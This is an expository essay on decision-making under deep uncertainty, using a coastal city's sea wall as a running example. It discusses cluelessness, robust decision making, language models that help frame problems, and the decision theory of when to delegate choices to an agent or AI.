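Thorstad's *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* offers a different defence, arguing that methods for deep uncertainty are heuristics, or practical shortcuts, that suit institutions. It does not claim that these rules define the right choice. Individuals already use heuristics, as when a shopper who wants a ripe, unblemished apple below a certain price checks apples one at a time and buys the first that qualifies. Heuristics save effort, and they sometimes give better results than elaborate methods because those methods can fit past data too closely.

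Thorstad doesn't think institutions can simply copy the shopper. They usually face higher stakes and have more resources for analysis, and their members may struggle to agree on what counts as satisfactory, so they need their own heuristics. His example is the Thames Estuary 2100 project, which had to plan London's flood defences for a century. The planners risked leaving historic districts exposed if they built too low and wasting billions of pounds if they built too high, and climate models could not reliably predict local conditions so far ahead. They supplemented conventional analysis with the newer methods. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, a shorter account published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes how such planners can use a first comparison to think of new wall designs and revise their list of futures.

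One objection is that a heuristic needs a record of success. Thorstad accepts that heuristics work well in some environments and badly in others, and that institutions can't appeal to evolution as a reason to trust theirs. A city planning for 2100 will wait decades for results it can use to judge its method. Reading the methods as heuristics answers the complaint that they aren't a complete theory of rational choice, but whether they work is still an empirical question.

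Ben-Haim's info-gap theory is a form of robust satisficing. Analysts start from their best estimate of the uncertain quantity and draw wider and wider sets of possibilities around it. An option's robustness is the size of the largest set within which its cost never exceeds the limit. If the best estimate is a rise of 40 cm and a wall keeps costs within the limit for any rise between 0 and 90 cm, the estimate can be up to 40 cm too high or 50 cm too low, so the wall's robustness is the smaller figure, 40 cm.

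The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich argues that the theory is really Wald's rule, since it takes the worst case within each set. He also objects that it considers only values near an estimate, which may be wildly wrong under severe uncertainty. Ben-Haim replies that the sets can grow without limit, so nobody has to name a worst case, and that the analysis measures how wrong the estimate can be and does not assume that it is nearly right.

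That reply answers the first criticism better than the second. A plan that tolerates moderate errors in both directions scores higher than one that fails soon after a small overshoot but copes with every very large rise. Preferring the first plan makes sense only if very large errors are less plausible than moderate ones, which is a judgement about probability much like the one Mogensen and Thorstad worry about.

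### Consequences nobody has thought of

All these rules use only the consequences listed in the table, which is a small world. If a high wall would also trap water from the river behind the town and cost the city 300, none of the rules would reveal it. People are always unaware of some consequences of their actions, and they understand others only vaguely.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that this problem is severe enough to undermine a whole class of reasons. He is concerned with impartial altruists, who want to choose whatever is best for everyone, everywhere and for all time. His argument has three premises:

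1. To prefer A to B on those grounds, it isn't enough that A seems good by some heuristic. One has to expect, in a broad sense, that an idealised version of oneself who could add up all the consequences would give A the higher expected value.
2. If one's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, one has no grounds for expecting A's value to be higher than B's, lower or equal.
3. People's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

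He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other for impartial altruistic reasons. This doesn't mean that all actions are equally good. If having no wall and building the low wall were equally good, a small discount on the wall would make it the better choice. But expected costs range from 38 to 110 with no wall and from 59.5 to 77.5 with the low wall, so a discount of 1 wouldn't justify preferring the wall. The conclusion doesn't apply to other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion, and it doesn't favour inaction.

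Several critics reply that people should act on their best guess anyway, and DiGiovanni answers their arguments. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill hold that unawareness challenges expected value no more than ordinary uncertainty does, since in both cases people lack information and can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least specify the outcomes they are trading off. Others suggest that unknown good and bad consequences cancel out in expectation. He answers that not knowing whether the net effect is good or bad gives no reason to think the consequences balance exactly, and that discovering one new consequence should change what people believe about the rest.

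Richard Ngo objects that ordinary decisions raise the same difficulty. Nobody has a complete model of a career or a marriage, yet people don't seem clueless about everything. DiGiovanni accepts that ordinary decisions differ from deeply uncertain ones only in degree. In his view, people become clueless when their comparison of the options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in a vague model. He thinks they can trust their comparisons if they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases.

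By that test, the council has some basis for judging whether a wall will hold back water, but it may well be clueless about how the wall will affect the welfare of everyone who ever lives. The question of where people will want to live in 2100 falls in between. The best-guess view has some appeal there, since even a vague guess draws on experience. But the forecasting tournaments lend little support to guesses so far ahead. The practical course is for the council to base its decision on the effects it can assess and set aside those it is clueless about.

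Philosophers call that approach bracketing. In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that one prize-winning essay defended a version of bracketing in which one act is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one. DiGiovanni, one of the three judges, found it more persuasive than he had before, but doubted that it would guide action. Almost any large choice is good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

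### Coin flips and simulated agents

In the winning essay, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) accepts sets of probabilities and tries to show that they still favour some actions. In one example, the probability of a claim X could be anything from below 1% to above 99%. The options are to save one life for certain, save 100 lives if X is true, or save 100 lives if X is false. Neither bet is better than the certain option at every probability in that range. But someone who flips a fair coin to choose between the bets saves 50 lives on average, whatever the probability of X, so flipping the coin is better than saving one life for certain.

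More generally, under standard assumptions, if an option isn't best on any probability in the set, some random mixture of the others beats it on every probability in the set. Thornley therefore recommends choosing an option that is uniquely best on at least one of those probabilities. For the city, where the chance of a large rise is between 2% and 20%, this rules out the high wall and permits either of the other two options, as maximality already did.

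Finding such options in real life is harder. Thornley proposed testing whether reflection could ever show an action to be better than close alternatives, such as giving $5 to a charity rather than $4.99 or $5.01. In the comments, he accepted the objection that this test fails because an action that is no better than the alternatives need not be worse than any of them. Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, thinks being best under one set of probabilities gives an action very little support, since the same action may look terrible under another.

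*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026) criticises maximality for being too sensitive to where people draw the boundary of the set of probabilities. In the sea wall example, if the chance of a large rise is between 2% and 9%, having no wall beats the low wall at every probability in the range. If the upper limit is 10%, neither beats the other. Vinding considers comparing the midpoints of the ranges instead. With an upper limit of 10%, the midpoints are 54 for no wall and 63.5 for the low wall, so having no wall is still better. With the original limit of 20%, they are 74 and 68.5, so the low wall is better. The verdict changes less abruptly under this rule, but it still depends on a boundary that, according to Clifton, nobody can draw with any precision.

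The competition received 76 essays, and the judges reported that none had significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was judging criticism of his own work. But the other two judges, Clifton and Andreas Mogensen, reached the same verdict.

*The Learning Trap* (2026), another entry, used simulation to test the practical effects of cluelessness. The person who submitted it disclosed that the AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the whole essay and its code. He chose the line of criticism from several the model proposed, and says he read the code and reproduced the results.

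In the first simulation, an agent could try any of ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful, or take a safe option worth nothing. It saw a noisy result each time it tried a project. There were 300 runs of 500 steps each. An agent with precise probabilities accumulated about 661 points on average. An agent with a wide set of probabilities, which picked at random among the options that no other option beat, accumulated about 670, which was statistically indistinguishable. A third agent had the same set of probabilities but tried a project only if it looked good under every probability in the set. It never tried one in any run, so it learned nothing and scored zero.

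That zero follows from the simulation's design, in which the agent's initial estimates ranged from bad to good for every project and only acting could narrow them. The simulation is still a useful warning against treating "we can't compare these" as a reason to do nothing. DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction as a default.

In a second simulation, without the feedback, the agent chose once between two actions whose values were equal and opposite, with nothing to indicate which was better. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess did no better than flipping a coin. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about this case.

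The third model compares staying in a familiar domain, which yields 1 point per step, with entering an unfamiliar one. The new domain yields 2 points per step with probability *p*. Otherwise the agent loses 50 points once and retreats, which also uses up a step. Compared with staying, exploring over *T* steps gains *T* points if it succeeds and loses 51 if it fails. It is therefore worthwhile on average if *pT* > 51(1 − *p*), or *p* > 51/(*T* + 51). This threshold is about 0.84 for 10 steps and 0.09 for 500. An agent with 500 steps should therefore explore even if it knows only that *p* lies between 0.15 and 0.9, because that whole range is above the threshold.

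With 250 steps the threshold is 0.17, and the same agent can no longer tell which option is better. *The Learning Trap* therefore depends on the horizon being long and known, and DiGiovanni objected that nobody knows how long they will have to use what they learn. He added that learning something new is much easier than learning everything that could reverse the verdict. In the model, one visit reveals the only fact that matters, and the possible harm has a fixed size. In practice, a city that tries a new kind of sea defence may learn a lot about waves without learning what will eventually go wrong.

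### What it costs to wait

Waiting is also an option, and it has its own costs. Suppose the city waits until its tide gauges show which rise is under way, then does whatever is cheapest for that rise. If flooding in the meantime costs *w*, the total cost of waiting is *w*, 80 + *w* or 100 + *w*, depending on the rise.

How much the city should be willing to pay to wait and find out whether the worst case is coming depends on the rule. On the city's best-guess probabilities, waiting costs 25 + *w* on average, which is less than the average cost of having no wall if *w* is below 25. The maximum regret from waiting is *w*, which is less than the low wall's if *w* is below 50. A council that uses Wald's rule looks only at the worst case, so it would pay nothing to wait, because the worst cost of waiting, 100 + *w*, is always more than the high wall's 100.

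These figures assume that the gauges will give a clear result while there is still time to build. If they don't, the city will have paid *w* and will face the same choice, perhaps with fewer options left. DiGiovanni says that saving resources until the situation is clearer might be justified even under severe unawareness, but he would want an argument for it that doesn't rest on arbitrary guesses. Such an argument has to include a reason to expect the situation to become clearer.

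The low wall lets the city act now and adjust later. Starting low and building up costs 50 more than a high wall if the rise is large, but saves 50 if it is small and 20 if it is medium. If the chance of a medium rise is 25%, the low wall has the lower expected cost unless the chance of a large rise exceeds 42.5%. The city can therefore choose the low wall without knowing the probabilities precisely.

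Small steps work less well for some decisions. A couple can't try out having a child, and waiting may teach them little about parenthood while closing off the option. Steps that look reversible can also turn out not to be. The city can raise its low wall later, but once people have built homes behind it, removing the wall and moving the district inland will be much harder than at the start.

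## Robust decision making and what it leaves to people

Planners have used computers on deeply uncertain problems for more than twenty years, but in robust decision making, their best-known method, the computer never picks the plan. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says the method aims for better decisions rather than better predictions. People are supposed to manage uncertainty through their choices instead of waiting for science to remove it.

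Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for the conditions that would make it fail, whereas conventional planning usually starts with a forecast and looks for a plan to suit it. The coastal city's council could start with the low wall and find out how far the sea would have to rise, and what else would have to happen, before that wall was a mistake, rather than spend years trying to forecast the local sea level in 2100.

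### The method step by step

Analysts and council members first frame the problem by listing the uncertainties they cannot control, the levers they can pull, the relationships that connect both to results, and the measures they will use to judge those results. The city's uncertainties might include the sea, the river behind the town and the number of people who will live behind the wall. Its levers might be the wall's height, restored marshland and building rules, and its measures might be cost and the number of flooded homes. People make all these choices, and they also set a range for each uncertainty, such as 0 to 1.5 metres of sea-level rise by 2100. Modellers then write the relationships into a program.

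Next, the computer draws many combinations of values from those ranges, spread as evenly as computing time allows, and simulates every strategy in every combination. Each combination is one future, and nobody has to say how probable it is. Testing ten strategies in 1,000 futures takes 10,000 runs. *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues, 2026) notes that real analyses can take hundreds of thousands or even millions of runs. People decide which strategies to test and how much computing to pay for.

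The computer then looks for the conditions in which a strategy fails, a step called scenario discovery. People first define failure, for example as a cost above some limit. The computer marks each run as a success or a failure and searches for simple descriptions that fit most of the failures. Suppose the low wall fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. The search might find that 180 futures have both a sea-level rise above 80 cm and a doubling of the population behind the wall, and that the wall fails in 120 of them. That description covers 120 of the 200 failures, so its coverage is 60%. The wall fails in 120 of the 180 futures described, so the density is 67%. Adding more conditions could raise the density, but the description would be harder to understand and might miss more of the failures. The software therefore offers several descriptions, and a person picks one.

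The computer shows the trade-offs by comparing how the strategies perform when the failure conditions hold and when they don't. If the low wall costs 60 more than the high wall when they hold and 20 less when they don't, the two cost the same on average when the chance *p* of those conditions satisfies 60*p* = 20(1 − *p*), or *p* = 25%. The council only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 25%. That may still be hard, but it is a much smaller question than what the city will be like in 2100.

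People can often use the results to find better strategies. A council member who sees that the low wall fails when the sea rises and the population doubles may propose limiting new homes behind it. The computer then runs the revised plan through the same futures. The plan may fail for a new reason, and the analysts can repeat the cycle as often as they like.

Finally, people deliberate. Lempert calls the whole process "deliberation with analysis" and says it helps stakeholders learn and build consensus. They may dispute the measures, ask for different ranges or go back to the beginning, and the computer reruns the analysis before the council votes.

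### California's water

Groves and Lempert (2007) applied the method to the water supply of California's South Coast region. Their model of urban water demand had 16 uncertain inputs describing the region's population, economy and water use. They compared 24 strategies that combined new supply projects with efficiency improvements, and simulated each one from 2000 to 2030 in 500 futures, for 12,000 combinations in all. Even 500 futures is a thin sample, since testing only a high and a low value of every input would take 2¹⁶, or 65,536, futures.

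Groves and Lempert used as their base case the strategy that did best on the demand projections of the state's Department of Water Resources. They set a limit on regret, counting the strategy as failing in any future where another strategy beat it on cost by more than a set amount.

They chose two of the descriptions that the software offered. In "Soft Landing", the base case invests too much and leaves the region with more water than it needs. In "Rapid Growth", it invests too little. The two descriptions use only 3 of the 16 inputs and together cover 75% of the failures. Their densities are 63% and 61%.

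For every 100 failures in the sample, the two scenarios capture 75, but they also include roughly 46 futures in which the base case did well enough. A water manager who read "Rapid Growth" as a list of conditions under which the plan fails would be wrong in about four out of ten of those futures, and would get no warning of a quarter of the failures. In return, a water board can discuss two named futures instead of the full model's 16 dimensions. The computer found the candidate scenarios, but Groves and Lempert judged the trade-off worthwhile.

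The study was a demonstration on a simplified problem, so no water agency had to choose a strategy at the end. Groves and Lempert also held everything except urban demand fixed, including the climate, so their analysis could show that the base case was vulnerable to fast growth but not that it was vulnerable to drought.

Water managers have since used such a tool in a real negotiation over how to operate the Colorado River after 2026. Schlumberger and colleagues describe the tool, which the United States Bureau of Reclamation built. Anyone with an interest in the river can enter a strategy and explore how it performs. The parties can thus test one another's proposals, but they still have to agree on one.

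### Plans with signposts

Many robust strategies leave part of the decision for later. Under an approach called adaptive pathways, planners choose some actions to take now, keep a set of options for the future, and name the conditions, called signposts, that they will monitor to decide when to switch from one to another. London's plan for the Thames Estuary is a standard example, and one guide uses it to show how to draw up pathways for a sea-level rise of up to 4 metres.

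A related method, adaptive policymaking, gives steps for building such a plan. Kwakkel and colleagues (2010) illustrate it with Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, whose managers want to keep or expand their share of European air traffic without making life worse for the people nearby. The basic plan is to run the existing runways more efficiently and start work on a new one. A new runway is certain to make more noise, so the managers pay for insulation or compensation from the start. The airline KLM may or may not move its main hub to Paris, so they hedge by attracting other carriers. They also monitor emissions from planes using the airport. If these rise by more than 10%, the managers raise landing fees for the dirtier planes.

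Computers can help draw the pathways and test the triggers, but people have to set the triggers, which also involves guessing. Suppose the city's low wall is safe until the sea has risen 60 cm, and raising the wall takes ten years. If the sea rises 1 cm a year, work has to start by the time it has risen 50 cm. At 2 cm a year, work has to start by 40 cm. The council must therefore decide how fast a rise to prepare for without knowing how fast the sea will rise.

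A trigger can also remove a later human judgement. If landing fees go up automatically, nobody at the airport reconsiders the increase when it happens. The managers chose the rule themselves in advance, so this differs from delegating the choice to another party. But it has some of the same weaknesses, since whoever wrote the rule may not have foreseen the circumstances in which it takes effect. Managers can guard against this by having a trigger start a review of the plan instead of changing it automatically.

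### Searching for a set of options

People supplied all 24 strategies in the California study, but there are often far too many possible plans to list. Schlumberger and colleagues give the example of a plan with 12 settings, each with ten possible values, which allows a trillion combinations. A computer that tested a thousand combinations every second would need more than thirty years to test them all.

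Many-objective search deals with this by improving plans gradually. In a common version, the computer starts with a varied batch of plans, keeps the better ones, combines and alters them to make a new batch, and repeats. It keeps the objectives separate instead of adding them into a single score, so it returns a set of non-dominated plans. A plan is non-dominated if no other plan that the search found does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose plan A scores 90 for electricity and 70 for irrigation, plan B scores 80 for both, and plan C scores 75 for both. B dominates C, so the search discards C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so somebody has to decide how much irrigation is worth giving up for electricity.

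Quinn and colleagues (2017) applied this kind of search to four connected reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin. An operating rule sets how much water each reservoir should release on a given day, based on the date, the water levels and the inflow, and specifying one takes 176 numbers. The objectives were hydropower, water for farming and flood protection for Hanoi, which lies downstream. In one version of the problem, the computer simulated each rule 1,000 times and scored it on each objective by its tenth-worst result.

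No computer could work out that the tenth-worst result is the right one to use. Someone who cared about typical years might use the median, and someone who cared only about catastrophe might use the worst. A main finding of the study was that even subtle differences in how the problem was formulated could produce significantly different sets of non-dominated rules. An official given one of these sets would have a real choice among its rules, but might never learn that another formulation would have produced different ones.

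### Structuring a decision and choosing within it

Making a decision involves structuring it and choosing an option. Structuring means settling which options to consider, which futures to distinguish and which results matter. For the sea wall, structuring means drawing up the table of costs, and choosing means applying a rule to that table. Most decision theory deals with choosing and takes the structure as given. Robust decision making is mainly a way of structuring decisions, which is why many of its applications have no single rule for choosing an option.

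Structuring requires a lot of judgement even in a very simple case. Brown and colleagues (2012) worked through an example based on the reservoirs that supply Boston. They first considered leaving the system as it was, and set a standard of 95% reliability, meaning a 95% chance of meeting the full demand for water in any given year. Their model related reliability to average temperature and rainfall, since more water evaporates in a hotter climate. They could then draw a line on a chart of temperature against rainfall to show in which climates the existing reservoirs would meet the standard.

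With this line, climate scientists only have to estimate how likely the climate is to end up on the dry side, rather than predict Boston's weather in detail, and they can choose their models for that purpose. But the dry side includes climates in which the reservoirs are 90% reliable and others in which they are 30% reliable, which would be very different to live in. The line also depends on the existing reservoirs. A larger system would have its own line, so a chart based on the present system may be a poor guide to comparing the two. Analysts can repeat the exercise with each option as the starting point, which helps, but people may then have several pictures of the problem and no agreed way to combine them.

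Scenario discovery also depends on judgements that are harder to see, because experts choose the ranges and tend to give wider ones to the factors they know least about. A wider range usually makes a factor account for more of the difference between success and failure, and so more likely to appear in the final scenarios. Bradley and Steele (2015) advise nearly the opposite, that the less people know about a factor's true value, the less priority they should give to representing it. Coverage and density also depend on the ranges, because both are calculated by counting sampled futures. If the city's analysts extended the range for sea-level rise from 1.5 to 2 metres, the low wall would fail in a larger share of futures, even if they had no new evidence about the sea. Mogensen and Thorstad's worry about hidden probabilities therefore applies here too.

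This division of labour still suits people who can reject a bad plan more easily than they can confirm that a plan is the best. Scenario discovery makes bad plans easier to spot, since a resident who doesn't know which plan is best can understand that the low wall tends to fail if the sea rises by more than 80 cm and the population behind it doubles. However, the computer can only find failures that follow from what people put into the model, however many futures it runs.

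### Whether these methods improve decisions

Supporters claim a great deal for these methods. Lempert thinks they can repair the broken conversations between policy experts, decision-makers and the public. Such claims are hard to test on real decisions, because a city can't plan its defences both with and without these methods and compare the results a century later.

In one smaller test, *Testing the scenario hypothesis*, Gong and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a management strategy for a fishery using a decision tool that presented the uncertainties either as scenarios or as a forecast. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but those who saw scenarios more often chose strategies that did well across the full range of uncertainty, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures. This is good evidence that such tools can make people choose more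 robust options. The experiment couldn't settle whether those are better decisions, because that depends on whether robustness is the right standard. The participants also didn't have to frame the problem themselves.

Planners have been slow to adopt these methods. Schlumberger and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of a catalogue of what is available, and set out to make one. They surveyed a mailing list of more than 1,400 researchers and practitioners, which produced 33 entries, and added 16 of their own. After screening, they had 28 resources, such as guides and training games, and 16 software tools.

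Most of the guides introduce the general ideas, often for water managers, and only five give in-depth technical instruction. Half of the resources include case studies, and three of those use only invented cases. The software is better. Three of the tools (EMA Workbench, Rhodium and openMORDM) support all the main kinds of analysis, and none of the 16 requires advanced programming. However, many run on Python, a fairly slow language, which is a problem when an analysis needs a million runs of a complicated model.

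The survey reached only people already in the field, so it can't show why others stay away. A catalogue would help planners who want to use the methods and don't know where to start, but it would do little for those who lack the time or whose superiors want a single forecast. The review also found that no tool focuses on how to assemble an adaptive plan, although planners can use any of them to explore the question. The software is therefore strongest at running and analysing problems that people have already framed.

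### Language models that help to frame the problem

Framing is slow partly because modellers have to turn residents' and officials' everyday descriptions of their problems into variables and equations. Language models might speed this up. In *LLM-assisted initial problem conceptualization in decision-making under deep uncertainty*, Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2025) reported that ChatGPT-5 turned two problem descriptions into correct working programs after a few rounds of human correction. They said other common models did slightly worse, but their one-page summary gives no figures.

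Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea more fully with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant. They asked the model to list the parts of the problem, describe the problem from the standpoint of different parties, combine these descriptions into one, and write the result as a program. A researcher checked each answer and asked for corrections until it was right. The researcher used a checklist for the first three steps and ran tests on the code for the last.

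One of the two problems concerns a town whose farms and factories pollute a lake. If *X* is this year's pollution, next year's is *X* + *a* + *X*²/(1 + *X*²) − *bX* + *e*. Here *a* is what the town adds, *e* is natural inflow, the fraction is pollution that the lake recycles, and *bX* is what it removes naturally. (The exponent 2 is uncertain.) Above the threshold where *X*²/(1 + *X*²) = *bX*, the lake recycles pollution faster than it removes it, and the damage becomes irreversible. If *b* is 0.42, as in the researchers' simulations, the threshold is about 0.54.

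In three of the four runs, the model did not at first represent this threshold correctly. In the run that the paper describes in detail, it treated the threshold as a constant, but the threshold depends on *b*, which nobody knows. If *b* were 0.3, the threshold would fall to about 0.33. A town that assumed the threshold was fixed at 0.54 could ruin its lake while believing it had a wide margin of safety.

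In the other problem, a company wants to estimate what a wind farm would earn competing with four other electricity producers, whose pricing strategies it doesn't know. Pei and colleagues tried a full description of this problem and a brief one that left out many details. They ran each version four times and averaged the number of corrections each stage needed.

| Stage | Lake | Electricity, full description | Electricity, brief description |
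|---|---|---|---|
| List the parts of the problem | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Describe it from different standpoints | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Combine the descriptions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write the program | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

When the description was complete, most of the trouble came from programming mistakes. In the lake run described in detail, the code looked up an uncertain quantity among the constants, searched for the threshold within the wrong limits, and miscoded the probability distribution for the natural inflow. In the electricity problem, the code misapplied the market's rule for accepting bids. After correction, the lake programs matched the standard published version apart from random variation.

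These results are encouraging about translation but are weaker evidence about framing, because the researchers had written out the correct answer beforehand and kept correcting the model until its output matched. A council facing deep uncertainty has no such answer to compare with. The lake problem is also a well-known benchmark with public code, which the model may have seen in training.

The brief electricity description came closest to a real case. From it, the model initially identified only about 8 of the 29 parts that the researchers had in mind, and it could hardly have found more, since the description omitted most of the others. The model also suggested that some supposedly constant quantities might shift over the long term. The researchers counted this as an error and had the model remove it, because their description held those quantities fixed. But a company deciding whether to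 invest in wind power might want to know what happens if average demand changes over twenty years. For similar reasons, Pei and colleagues didn't use the "Thinking" version of ChatGPT 5.2, which consistently added components that nobody had mentioned. Such additions are a nuisance when the aim is to reproduce a known model, but some may be the most useful part of the answer for people worried about what they have overlooked.

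Pei and colleagues suggest that language models can also bring in parties the planners forgot. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they told the model which two standpoints to take. For the lake, these were the local community and the environmental regulator. The model filled in the details with little help, proposing, for instance, that the regulator could cap emissions, tax pollution or remove it from the water.

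AI could in principle also help at other stages, by scanning for emerging problems that belong on the agenda, combining known ideas into new options, modelling scenarios to help select among those options, and speeding up experiments once a plan is under way. These uses are proposals, and the two studies of language models cover only problem formulation. Neither study compares its results with what modellers and stakeholders would have produced without the model, or measures how much time the model saved.

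Pei and colleagues recommend the method only for a first draft, which experts should then check and complete. They warn that small changes in wording can change the model's answers, and that problems with many interacting parts need to be broken up first. A stronger model would probably make fewer programming mistakes, and good tests can catch many of the rest. Checking whether the draft describes the right problem is harder. A program that leaves out the river behind the town can pass every test of its code, so the council still needs someone who knows about the river to read the draft before the computer starts simulating possible futures.

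## When it is rational to let another decide

Robust decision making leaves the choice of a plan with people. A council that distrusts its own judgement may still want to hand the choice over, but under premise 2 this is justified only if the council can judge the delegate's decisions. Everyday practice seems to count against that premise, since patients let surgeons decide how to operate although few of them could tell a good operation from a bad one. Decision theorists have worked out fairly exactly what someone must believe about a delegate for delegation to be rational, and their conditions do not require the ability to judge each of the delegate's decisions.

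### Other ways to avoid a decision

Delegating is a second-order decision, because it settles who will make another decision. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) treat it as one of several strategies for avoiding an ordinary decision or making it easier. They offer the admittedly crude generalization that rational people try to minimise the burden of reaching decisions plus the harm from the resulting mistakes. The strategies differ in who makes the effort and when. The examples below are for the coastal city.

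| Strategy | Example | Effort beforehand | Effort at the time of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Never build homes below the five-metre line | High | Low |
| Presumption | Build none there unless someone shows a strong reason | High | Fairly low |
| Small steps | Build a low wall and look again in twenty years | Low | Low |
| Picking | Draw lots between two sites for the wall | Low | Low |
| Delegation | Let a flood agency decide | Low | High, but the delegate bears it |

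Rules suit decisions that come up often, such as building permits, and decisions that other people need to plan around. They produce mistakes because they allow no exceptions, and to write a good rule, people must foresee the cases it will cover. Rules are therefore poorly suited to a one-off decision under deep uncertainty, such as a flood plan. A presumption works better when surprises are likely, because nobody has to list the exceptions in advance and people can act on it without knowing whether an exception applies.

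Small steps and picking take little effort, both before the decision and when it is made. Small steps leave some of the effort to those who decide later, and can repeat the same error many times. People pick when the stakes are trivial, as with toothpaste, but Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit note that they also pick when the options differ so much that they don't know where to begin.

Delegation saves the delegator effort but may not reduce the total effort, because the delegate may be slow. Finding a delegate can also take a lot of work. A council may split over whether to delegate and then over whom to choose, and settling these disputes can take enough effort to rule delegation out. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit think delegation is worth considering when a suitable delegate is available and there is something inappropriate about making the decision oneself. Legislatures hand decisions to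 environmental agencies because they lack information, can't agree on values, or expect lobbyists to push them towards a bad choice. They also do it to escape blame. A council could hand its flood plan to an AI to escape blame too, whether or not the AI would choose well.

The delegate can itself use any of these strategies. An agency may write rules, consult someone else or toss a coin. A council that delegates to a program with a fixed rule for choosing has in effect adopted that rule.

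Benk and Sokol apply this list to AI, and they use "delegating" loosely, to include acting on a system's recommendation. They complain that researchers who study trust in AI ask only whether the delegate deserves trust, when the person could have used a strategy other than delegation. The city, for example, might do better to build the low wall and wait than to search for the best adviser.

To compare the harm from mistakes, the council needs some idea of how many mistakes the delegate would make and how bad they would be. Under deep uncertainty it may have very little idea, so it needs to know exactly how much it must believe about the delegate for delegation to be rational.

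### Total trust

Suppose a delegator is considering whether to let an agent, either a person or an AI, choose for them. Assume for now that the two want the same things and differ only in their beliefs. The delegator doesn't know what the agent believes, but has a view of how the agent's beliefs vary with the facts. For example, if the sea is going to rise a lot, an agent with good data is more likely to expect a large rise.

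A decision problem is a finite set of options, and the agent picks the one with the highest expected value by its own probabilities. Those probabilities depend on the state, so its choice may too. Delegating is therefore a gamble whose value in each state is the value of the option the agent would choose in that state. The delegator can calculate the expected value of this gamble and compare it with the expected value of each option.

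Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, asked when someone should be willing to delegate every possible decision problem, in the sense of always expecting to do at least as well that way as by choosing alone. Their answer is total trust. Let E stand for the delegator's expected value and A for the agent's. The delegator totally trusts the agent if, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*,

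E[*X* | A(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*.

A person totally trusts an agent if, whenever the person learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least *t*, the person expects it to be at least *t* too. Dorst and colleagues prove that a person is willing to delegate every decision problem to an agent if and only if the person totally trusts that agent.

If a delegator's trust in an AI is less than total, there is some decision the delegator should keep. Suppose the council would expect a wall to save only 90 after learning that an AI expects it to save at least 100. Now suppose the choice is between the wall and a guaranteed saving of just under 100. The AI picks the wall whenever it expects the wall to save 100 or more. In exactly those cases the council expects the wall to save only 90, so it would prefer the guaranteed saving.

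*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to AI and illustrates it with two states, *a* and *b*. The delegator thinks each has a probability of 0.5. One option is worth 1 in *a* and −1 in *b*, and the other is worth −1 in *a* and 1 in *b*.

| True state | Agent's probability of *a* | Agent's expected payoff from betting on *a* | Agent's expected payoff from betting on *b* | Agent's choice | Actual payoff |
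|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 | Bet on *a* | 1 |
| *b* | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | Bet on *b* | 1 |

If the delegator chooses alone, either bet has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Delegating yields 1 in both states, so its expected payoff is 1.

The delegator in this example can't tell whether betting on *a* is a good decision and can't check the agent's choice, but delegating is still clearly right. If premise 2 means that people must be able to assess each of the delegate's choices, the example refutes it. The delegator does need a well-founded view of how the agent's opinions vary with the facts. The example assumes the delegator has this view, but how anyone could form one about a real AI is a separate and harder question.

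Total trust also differs from copying the agent's opinions. In the example, the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to *a* only when *a* is true, so a delegator who learned that figure should become certain of *a*. Dorst and colleagues reject the traditional principle that people who defer to experts should adopt the experts' probabilities once they learn them. The principle fails when experts are unsure that their own opinions deserve deference, as sensible experts often are.

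They also reject the most popular replacement as too weak, because it would let someone defer to an agent that is reliably wrong. They describe an agent that always gives a probability of 0.8 to whichever of two states is false. Offered the two bets above, it picks the losing bet every time, so anyone who delegates to it is certain to lose 1. Someone who knew this could still benefit from the agent by asking for its opinion and doing the opposite.

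### Agents that know something and still choose badly

An agent can be a bad delegate without being perverse. Suppose an agent gives *a* a probability of 0.8 when *a* is true and 0.6 when *b* is true. It has some information, since it is more confident of *a* when *a* is true. The agent can accept or decline a bet that pays 1 if *a* is true and loses 1.4 if *b* is true.

In state *a* the agent expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.52 from the bet, and in state *b* it expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.04, so it accepts in both states. The delegator, who gives each state a probability of 0.5, expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.4 = −0.2 from delegating, compared with 0 from declining the bet. Total trust fails because the agent expects at least 0.04 in either state, so learning this doesn't change the delegator's own expectation of −0.2.

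The same agent would be a good delegate for a riskier bet. If the loss in *b* were 2, it would expect 0.4 in *a* and −0.2 in *b*, so it would accept only in *a*, where the bet wins. Delegating would then be worth 0.5. The agent is biased towards *a*, and whether this matters depends on the stakes.

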